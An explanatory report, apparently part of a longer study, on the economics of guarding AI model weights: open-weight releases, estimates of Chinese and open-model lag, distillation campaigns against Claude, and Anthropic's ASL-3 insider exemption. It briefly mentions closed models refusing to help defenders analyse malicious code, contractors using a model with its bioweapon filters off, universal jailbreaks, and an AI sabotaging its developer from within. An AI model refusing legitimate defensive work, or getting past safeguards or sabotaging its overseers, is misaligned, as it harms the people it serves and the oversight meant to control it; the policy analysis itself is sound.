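In Commey's baseline, attackers gain access at a total rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years respectively. Keeping a model closed gives attackers an advantage in access whenever their rate is higher than the defenders'. This does not settle whether the developer should publish, because a release also helps low-skilled criminals who would otherwise have no substitute, and nobody can undo it.

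The formula shows how long weight security delays attackers. Suppose theft contributes 0.25 a year to the attackers' total rate of 0.95. Perfect security would remove that route and raise their average wait from 1.05 to 1.43 years, a gain of four and a half months. Now suppose rivals publish strong models so often that the other routes have a combined rate of 4 a year. Perfect security would then lengthen the average wait from about 86 days to 91. The public would gain only five days, because the attackers would soon have downloaded a model just as good.

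Security matters more when the developer gives defenders a head start. Early access helps only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the model becomes public. In the baseline, defenders need almost five months on average to put it in place, and Commey's formula gives a one-year head start about a 70% chance of success. If poor security and other leaks raised the rate at which attackers get a substitute to 4 a year, that chance would fall to about 38%. A developer that plans to publish anyway would bear little of the loss, so it could easily spend too little on protecting the weights in the meantime. The danger may be greater than these estimates suggest, because Commey leaves out leaks from the defenders who receive early copies.

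Commey also ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the AI model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges of the assumptions. Keeping the AI model closed was best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the ranges and in 7.7% when Commey narrowed them. The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute.

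A developer pursuing profit could make the wrong choice about whether to publish its weights. Commey points out that closed access protects subscription revenue even when it does nothing for security, so a company may keep a model closed for too long. A company may also publish too readily if the release undercuts a competitor or establishes a standard while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

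### Does competition from open models reduce spending on safety?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which competition from open-weight models does not change how much a closed provider invests in safety. This result seems to conflict with the substitution effect.

The model has one AI provider and several competing firms that use its system, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider can reduce such mistakes for all the firms through extra safety training, and each firm can do some training of its own. The provider decides how much to invest and then bargains with each firm over the fee.

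A free open-weight model can lower a provider's fee without changing how much safety training adds to it. Suppose the provider's system is worth $100 to a customer, and the two sides split the gain from a deal equally. With no alternative, the customer pays $50. If safety training raises the system's value to $110, the fee rises to $55. Now suppose the customer could instead use a free open-weight model worth $40 to them. The gain from a deal is then only $60, so the fee is $30. The same safety training raises it to $35, which is still a $5 increase.

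This result doesn't carry over to weight security, because the financial return on security comes from protecting the provider's fee, whereas the return on safety training comes from a better product. If a thief gave every customer a perfect free copy of the system, customers would have no reason to pay, and the provider would lose its entire fee.

| Value of the open model to a customer (invented) | Fee | Extra fee from safety training | Loss if a thief gives the system away |
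|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | $50 | $5 | $50 |
| $40 | $30 | $5 | $30 |
| $90 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

The better the open model, the less the provider can lose from theft, as the substitution effect implies. Only security that improves the service for customers, such as keeping their data confidential, works like safety training. Customers would pay more for it whatever alternatives they had, as long as they could tell they were getting it.

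Tsoy's result also assumes that no firm gains enough of an advantage from AI to drive its competitors out of the market, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. It applies only while customers stay with the closed provider. Safety investment is generally lower when firms use the open model itself, because no single provider invests on behalf of them all.

### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

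The release of Kimi K3 alarmed many people in Silicon Valley and Washington, and the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers. On 24 July, a large group of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

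Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues for openness on security grounds. The signatories say that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also concede that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them.

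The argument about single points of failure has some merit. If only three companies have a capability, a thief who breaks into one of them gains a large advantage over everyone else. Publishing the capability removes that advantage, but it does so by giving the capability to every would-be thief. Publication therefore improves security only if defenders make better use of the capability than attackers do.

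The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for the claim about defenders. The company's staff first tried to investigate the attack with closed models, which refused to analyse the malicious code. The staff finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they ran on their own machines. This is one case, and Commey notes that providers could also offer identified defenders emergency access to closed models.

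In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He called for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

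Both sides had commercial interests. Closed developers stand to benefit if the government scrutinises open models more closely, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed two days before the letter came out. Anthropic also had its own grievance. According to The Next Web, the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. The letter's signatories included chip makers and cloud companies, which can earn money when customers run open models. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right about defenders.

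A ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would give closed developers more reason to invest in security, because it would protect their profits and so give them more to lose from theft. It would hardly change the threat, because foreign states and criminals could still download those models and would gain about as much as before from stealing a slightly better one.

Mandatory testing would lengthen the time an open-weight developer has to keep its models secret. If tests added two months in the running example, the security programme would be worth $120 million, still less than its cost of $170 million. A model could also fail the tests and have to stay closed. Its developer would then be protecting a model too dangerous to publish with security it had chosen for a model it expected to give away.

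## How fast followers shorten the value of a secret

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose its lead, because a rival may build an equally good model within months. Under Premise 3, fast followers reduce the developer's own loss from theft, because a thief can take away only the months of lead that remain.

In the running example, the developer earned $200 million a month from a 12-month lead, and a security programme that cut the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points was worth $360 million. If a follower catches up after four months, a theft costs at most $800 million. The programme is then worth $120 million, which is $50 million less than its cost of $170 million, a cost that stays the same however short the lead is. Slower research still sets the developer back 0.6 months a year, which is 5% of a 12-month lead but 15% of a four-month lead.

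The programme again breaks even at about 5.7 months. Published estimates of the gap between leaders and followers range from a couple of weeks to ten months, so the developer's decision depends on which estimate it believes.

### Estimates of the gap

Researchers usually measure how far a follower trails the leader by testing the follower's model, finding an earlier model from the leader with a similar score, and counting the months between the two release dates.

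The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight and closed models. It finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate.

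The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer gaps. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each task has a difficulty, *δ*:

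**chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))**

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

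In July, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026) found a smaller gap. Z.ai had released the model in June, and it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. At hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on 70 short hacking tasks and by almost seven months on a simulated attack on a company network. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025 it had measured gaps of six to ten months.

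Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led some observers to conclude that the gap between Chinese and American AI had almost closed. K3 trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the rankings of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

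In hacking tests, however, K3 was far behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The assessment also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 turned none into such attacks.

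The estimates in months fall on both sides of the running example's break-even point:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lead | Value of the $170 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months | $210 million |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months | $120 million |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months | $240 million |
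| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months | $180 million |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months | $120 million to $210 million |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Open-weight models trailed by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, but by four to six months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data by accident.

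DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched American models that were two months old. In CAISI's tests, it scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and 44% to 78% on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. DeepSeek acknowledges a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

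Some widely reported figures are percentages, which are hard to convert into months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Stanford University's AI Index gave 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability when both models are close to full marks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on a mathematics competition but 34 points behind on PortBench.

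Even Epoch AI's index allows more than one estimate of the lag, because new models arrive at irregular intervals. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 that November. K2.6 was therefore five months behind Gemini or eight months behind GPT-5. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6, from 148 to 159, also includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

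The average lag also depends on how it is measured. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about eight points in early 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise eight points, but the release dates give a lag of only four months.

Release dates can also understate the lead, because developers finish models before they release them. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant used the release dates of Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate a gap of under two months. Another estimated about six months, replying that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February and that Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The longer estimate is the relevant one for weight security, because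 a thief can steal a model as soon as the file exists.

A leading American developer's nearest rival may be another American company. In Epoch's data for spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of one another, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. These companies already divide the profit at the top of the market among themselves. If a Chinese company stole one developer's model and could serve it widely, that developer would lose some of this shared profit rather than a monopoly.

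The number of followers matters too, because the first one to catch up ends the lead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Suppose each follower would need 12 months on average, with the same chance of success every month. If three followers worked independently, the first would catch up after an average of four months. Real followers share methods and face the same chip shortage, so extra followers shorten the lead by less than this.

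By November 2026, some observers expected the gap to widen again. The US government had restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and American developers had made distillation harder. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could reach nine months. With a nine-month gap, the programme in the running example would be worth $270 million.

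### How followers catch up

A follower has an easier task than a leader even if it copies nothing. It knows the goal is achievable, and it can spend its money on methods that have already worked. It can also read what others publish, such as Moonshot's technical report on K3.

Researchers who move to a competitor also take knowledge with them. Even if they take no files, they can hardly forget which approaches failed, and much of what they know may be general skill that the old employer has no right to keep.

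A follower that has learned the newer methods needs less computing power than the leader did to reach the same performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. At that rate, a company arriving seven months after the leader needs only about 55% as much, which partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

Followers also pass their lower costs on to customers. At list prices, UK AISI would have paid about $85 to run one long hacking test on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two Chinese models did not get as far as Opus 4.6, but a customer with easier work may not need the best model, so a leader can lose revenue before anyone matches its model.

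Distillation is the most disputed route. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small-scale example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

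### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a far larger scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

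Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower that works this way starts to catch up within a day of a release.

It also pays little for the data. Assuming 20,000 tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would cost less than $5 million. That is under half of what RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading state agency, and the buyer runs little risk of failure.

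In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the companies that Anthropic had named, and wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also repeated the White House's accusation about Fable and Kimi K3. Their central claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

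China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private talks in July, when, AsiaOne reports, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

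China is right that distillation is a common technique, and the American agencies and Anthropic accept that it has legitimate uses. But Anthropic objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms, which China's general defence of the technique doesn't address.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped the followers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

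The public evidence fits the second view better. The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign adds to a model. The advisory also contains at least one chronological error. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The error is a reason for caution about the details, though it doesn't refute the general accusation.

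The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to both the new chip rules and tighter blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay would have been good evidence that Z.ai relied on distillation if only the blocks had changed, but the two changes came too close together in November 2026 to separate their effects.

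K3's poor results on hacking are another clue, because The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain them. One plausible reason is that a follower can learn only from answers the leader is willing to sell. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the safeguards on the public versions limit help with hacking, so distillers would have had few good examples to train on.

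### What distillation does to the incentive

Distillation weakens the case for guarding weights because it shortens the developer's lead, which reduces what a theft can take, and because it gives followers a cheap alternative to stealing. At the developer's own valuation of $200 million a month, a theft that gains four months instead of 12 is worth $800 million instead of $2.4 billion. By Ebel and Mitra's rule, the developer could then deter a $10 million operation by keeping the thief's chance of success below about 1.3%, instead of 0.4%.

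Training on a model's outputs also makes some public harm possible without any theft of weights, so guarding the weights better would not prevent it. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems.

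Developers still have a strong reason to protect their services from distillation. Suppose the developer in the running example brings out one leading model a year, and blocking distillation would lengthen its lead from four months to eight. The four extra months would be worth $800 million, compared with $120 million for the weight security programme. Distillation is already happening, while theft has only a 20% chance of happening, so a developer with a limited budget would deal with distillation first.

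Anthropic's response fits this reasoning. It built systems to detect distillation, tightened its checks on certain kinds of accounts, and began sharing information with other developers and cloud providers. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival. Few of these measures would stop someone from copying the weights file.

But stopping rivals from distilling its models would make a developer's weights more valuable. With an eight-month lead, the weight security programme is worth $240 million and pays for itself. A developer that was right to reject the programme while rivals were distilling its models would have to reconsider once it stopped them.

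A longer wait for followers would also make theft more attractive. Suppose that blocks on distillation and a shortage of chips lengthen a follower's wait for an equivalent model from six months to 12. At $200 million a month, the value of a stolen copy doubles from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion, and the chance of success at which a $10 million operation breaks even falls from about 0.8% to 0.4%. The American measures of November 2026 may therefore have increased the temptation to steal weights, even as they protected the lead.

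A follower short of chips has a particular reason to want the weights themselves. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, since the follower still has to train a model on the answers. Stolen weights are already trained, so the follower needs only enough chips to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running K3, far fewer than the many thousands that companies use to train such a model.

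The same shortage would make it hard for a Chinese company with a stolen model to take over the developer's market. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, according to Federal Reserve figures that Just Security cites. More of the harm from a theft might therefore fall on the public than on the developer.

A short lead reduces the developer's loss from a theft more reliably than it reduces the public's. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. In Commey's baseline, defenders need almost five months on average to put protections in place. If the gap is only four to seven months, they need nearly all of it, and a theft in the first month could leave them exposed.

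### Greenblatt's argument about a competitive China

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 persuaded many people that China was closer to the United States in AI than they had thought. Shortly afterward, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025) that the gap was already going to be small if very capable AI arrived soon, because China would probably steal the leading American models and the methods behind them.

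Greenblatt also expected that if a Chinese company took the lead and kept its model closed, the United States would steal the model. The two countries would therefore have roughly equal models, but they would differ in computing power, how long each took to adapt to a stolen model, and how well each used it. Greenblatt thought computing power mattered most.

On this view, a competitive Chinese industry makes security "somewhat less appealing", and especially harder to justify politically. It also makes theft more useful to China, since companies with skilled engineers can put a stolen model to work sooner. Greenblatt still considered improvements in security important, and wanted very strong security in place before AI far surpassed humans. The argument follows three stages of ability:

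| Stage of AI | Security Greenblatt expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the work of AI researchers tenfold | Perhaps SL3 or lower | Easy to steal for anyone who tries |
| Outperforms top human experts | Perhaps SL4 or lower | Probably stolen |
| Far beyond human ability | Better, partly because AI helps to build it | Probably not stolen |

No public evidence since then confirms that China has stolen a frontier developer's weights. The distillation campaigns suggest that Chinese companies will take capabilities from American models when it is easy, but buying answers under false names is much easier than breaking into the systems that store weights. The persistent gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence against theft on behalf of companies. If Chinese developers regularly received copies of the newest American models, they would probably not have trailed by four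 to eight months in mid-2026, and K3 would probably have been better at hacking. However, an intelligence agency could have stolen a model and kept it to itself, and benchmark results would not show that.

The claim that the United States would steal model weights from a Chinese developer that took the lead remains untested. By Epoch's measure, no Chinese company has led since 2023, and anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. The prediction is plausible, since American intelligence agencies would have the same motives as Chinese ones. If it is right, a Chinese developer that closed its models and took the lead would need much stronger security than it has needed so far.

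Greenblatt's emphasis on computing power has held up best. Greenblatt argued that export controls should cover chips for running models as well as chips for training them, because a country with stolen weights needs only the chips for running them. Tencent announced in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributed the slowdown in Chinese development to American chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

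The political prediction has been less accurate. Seth (2026) reported in July, in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, that Anthropic had asked for tighter export controls to preserve the American lead as Chinese models improved. In September, the three security agencies issued advice on stopping distillation. So competition made several kinds of protection more popular in Washington. But these measures protect chips and model outputs, and they don't require a developer to slow its research. Greenblatt's prediction applies most directly to strict weight security, which does slow research and so looks harder to justify the closer the follower is.

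## Employee access to models and what restricting it costs

Under Premise 4, restricting employees' access to the weights makes security more expensive because it slows research. In the running example, an assumed 5% slowdown accounts for $120 million of the security programme's $170 million cost. If research slowed by 15% instead, the developer would lose 1.8 months a year, worth $360 million, and the programme would cost $410 million. The developer would turn it down because it would gain only $360 million from the programme, even though the public would also save $1.5 billion.

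How much access restrictions slow research depends on how many employees have to work directly with the weights and what the restrictions stop them from doing.

### Using a model, experimenting on it and copying it

Most employees only need to send the model requests through a restricted interface, much as a customer does. This includes sales staff, most software engineers, and testers who check how the model responds to dangerous questions. Someone with this access can misuse the model but can't copy its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to one of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, according to The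 Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Researchers often need to experiment on the model's internals. They run their own code on the machines that hold the weights to train the model further, change some of its weights, or record its intermediate computations. The people who develop the next model work this way, and so do many safety researchers. Interpretability researchers, for example, study a model's internal activity to learn how it produces answers. Other safety researchers train a model to behave deceptively and then check whether their monitoring catches it.

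Very few employees need to copy a model's weights. Software moves them from the training machines to the ones that serve customers, and only the engineers who maintain that software need control over the process. But code that can read every weight can usually also write those weights somewhere else, so a developer has to build special tools if it wants researchers to run experiments without being able to copy the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give its researchers tools that did not require direct access to the weights, and to replace permanent access with temporary access that a colleague had to approve.

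### What changes in a day's work

A researcher might want to know whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. On an ordinary system, they write a short program, download a free software package to help with the analysis, look at the result, and try again, perhaps a dozen times a day.

Under strict security, a second person reads a researcher's program before it runs, because a few innocent-looking lines could copy the weights. The machines are on a network isolated from the internet, so someone must inspect any outside software package and bring it in. The developer may write its own version instead, but that takes time and isn't always safer, since fewer people have looked for its flaws. If a monitoring system raises a false alarm, the researcher may have to wait for someone to unlock their account.

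The researcher also has fewer people to ask for help. A colleague on another team may have tried the same experiment and failed, but the researcher won't hear about it if the two teams can't share results. The developer may also bar the researcher from using the newest model as an assistant if it doesn't yet trust the model near sensitive systems. That restriction becomes a bigger handicap as AI does more of the research.

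The cost of review depends on how many researchers need direct access to the weights. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each researcher with direct access submits ten programs a day and a colleague spends six minutes checking each one. The checks take an hour a day per researcher, or 12.5% of an eight-hour day. If every researcher has direct access and research slows in proportion, the slowdown costs $300 million a year in the running example. If only one researcher in five needs direct access and the rest can work through a restricted interface, it costs $60 million.

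Waiting for approval can slow research more than the review itself. A researcher who runs four-hour experiments one after another, and waits two hours for approval each time, completes a third fewer. Someone running several experiments at once loses less.

Restricting access may hurt safety research more than other research, because so much of it consists of probing the newest model in unplanned ways. This is unproven, since the people who make models more capable also need to work on the models' internals. A developer could give its safety researchers wider access than other employees, but each exception adds another person who could steal the weights.

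### Measured costs and guesses

Staffing is one of the few security costs with a published figure. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that 5.2% of employees work in security and related roles, at the low end of the 5% to 10% the company had expected to need. These employees protect much more than weights, including customer data and cloud systems.

No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much strict security slows its research. Anthropic says that its new rules for reviewing code did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but gives no figure. The 20 experts who contributed to RAND's report on algorithmic insights gave no percentage either, though they largely agreed that the strictest measures would be costly. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that, in general, neither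 side disputed the cost of strong security or the need for it.

The 5% and 15% slowdowns in the running example are therefore illustrations, and Ladish's estimate that SL5 would take a third of a company's budget is a guess. A developer could get better evidence by introducing strict rules in some teams before others and comparing how many experiments each team completes.

Even without a measurement, a developer can work out how much delay it should accept. In the running example, a year of research time is worth 12 × $200 million, or $2.4 billion, and the programme's direct cost is $50 million. The programme pays for itself as long as:

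**slowdown < (benefit of the programme − $50 million) ÷ $2.4 billion**

| Lead | Benefit to the developer | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $360 million | 12.9% |
| 7 months | $210 million | 6.7% |
| 4 months | $120 million | 2.9% |
| 2 months | $60 million | 0.4% |

Fast followers and open releases therefore make premise 4 matter more. A developer with a 12-month lead can tolerate a good deal of inconvenience, but one with a four-month lead should reject any programme that takes more than about 15 minutes of each researcher's eight-hour day.

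### Anthropic's exemption for insiders

Employees who work directly with the weights are the hardest people to guard against without slowing research. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against them.

At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until then, the company's models had needed only ASL-2 security, which should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". A model needed ASL-3 safeguards once Anthropic could no longer rule out that it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

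Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and untargeted attacks by states, but not state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic. At first, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered basic insiders, who have no lasting access and cannot request temporary access.

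Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The company had not established that the model needed this level of protection, but could not rule it out.

The amended standard requires less than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. RAND's example of an insider that SL3 should stop is a senior member of the research team, who would probably count as sophisticated under Anthropic's definition.

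Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision" and gave a separate reason for each of the two abilities. Its weapons scenarios involve many people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model. For the automation of research, its main concern was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not require stealing the weights.

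Critics outside the company replied that a single theft can also spread a model to many people, since an employee might steal it for money and the buyer might then resell or leak it. Their stronger objection was that a model that can do a junior researcher's work could speed up a less careful rival's research, which makes it worth stealing even if sabotage is the greater danger. ASL-3 security also had to last until models reached the next threshold, which was set as high as a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

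The exemption could also weaken protection against attackers the standard still covered. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If that employee could copy the weights alone, so could the criminals. Anthropic's two-party control partly addresses this risk. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This makes it less likely that criminals could copy the weights with one stolen account.

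The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic had not met the original standard and had lowered it to release the model. No public evidence settles this. The company may have complied by other means, since its policy allowed temporary measures such as keeping the weights on a purpose-built isolated network. Without such measures, it would have had to delete the weights. Anthropic published the amendment and its reasons, but outsiders could not check how closely its security had matched the earlier wording.

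The standard no longer requires protection against the employees whom the amendment excluded, but the two-party rule applies to them. On the day of the release, Anthropic also said it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. It did not mention slower research among its reasons for the amendment. The amendment is what we would expect if premise 4 is true, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's motive was to avoid slowing research.

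### The dispute over how many people it covers

The standard did not say how many people counted as sophisticated insiders. The question came up again in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centres would run Claude, as Amazon's and Google's already did. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, Habryka (2025) argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to extract the weights from machines in the company's own data centres. The standard required Anthropic to be able to stop corporate espionage teams, and Habryka doubted that it could.

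Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it ran its models, including the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the May amendment had excluded Habryka's scenario from the standard. He thought "insider" could naturally include people at a partner company with authorised access. Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors.

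Habryka had expected the exemption to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading would extend it to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who fell under the definition, and said he did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Anthropic gave no figure of its own.

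The difference could matter a great deal. If each person has the same small chance, *p*, of stealing the weights in a year or letting someone else steal them, and *n* people have access, the chance of at least one theft is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

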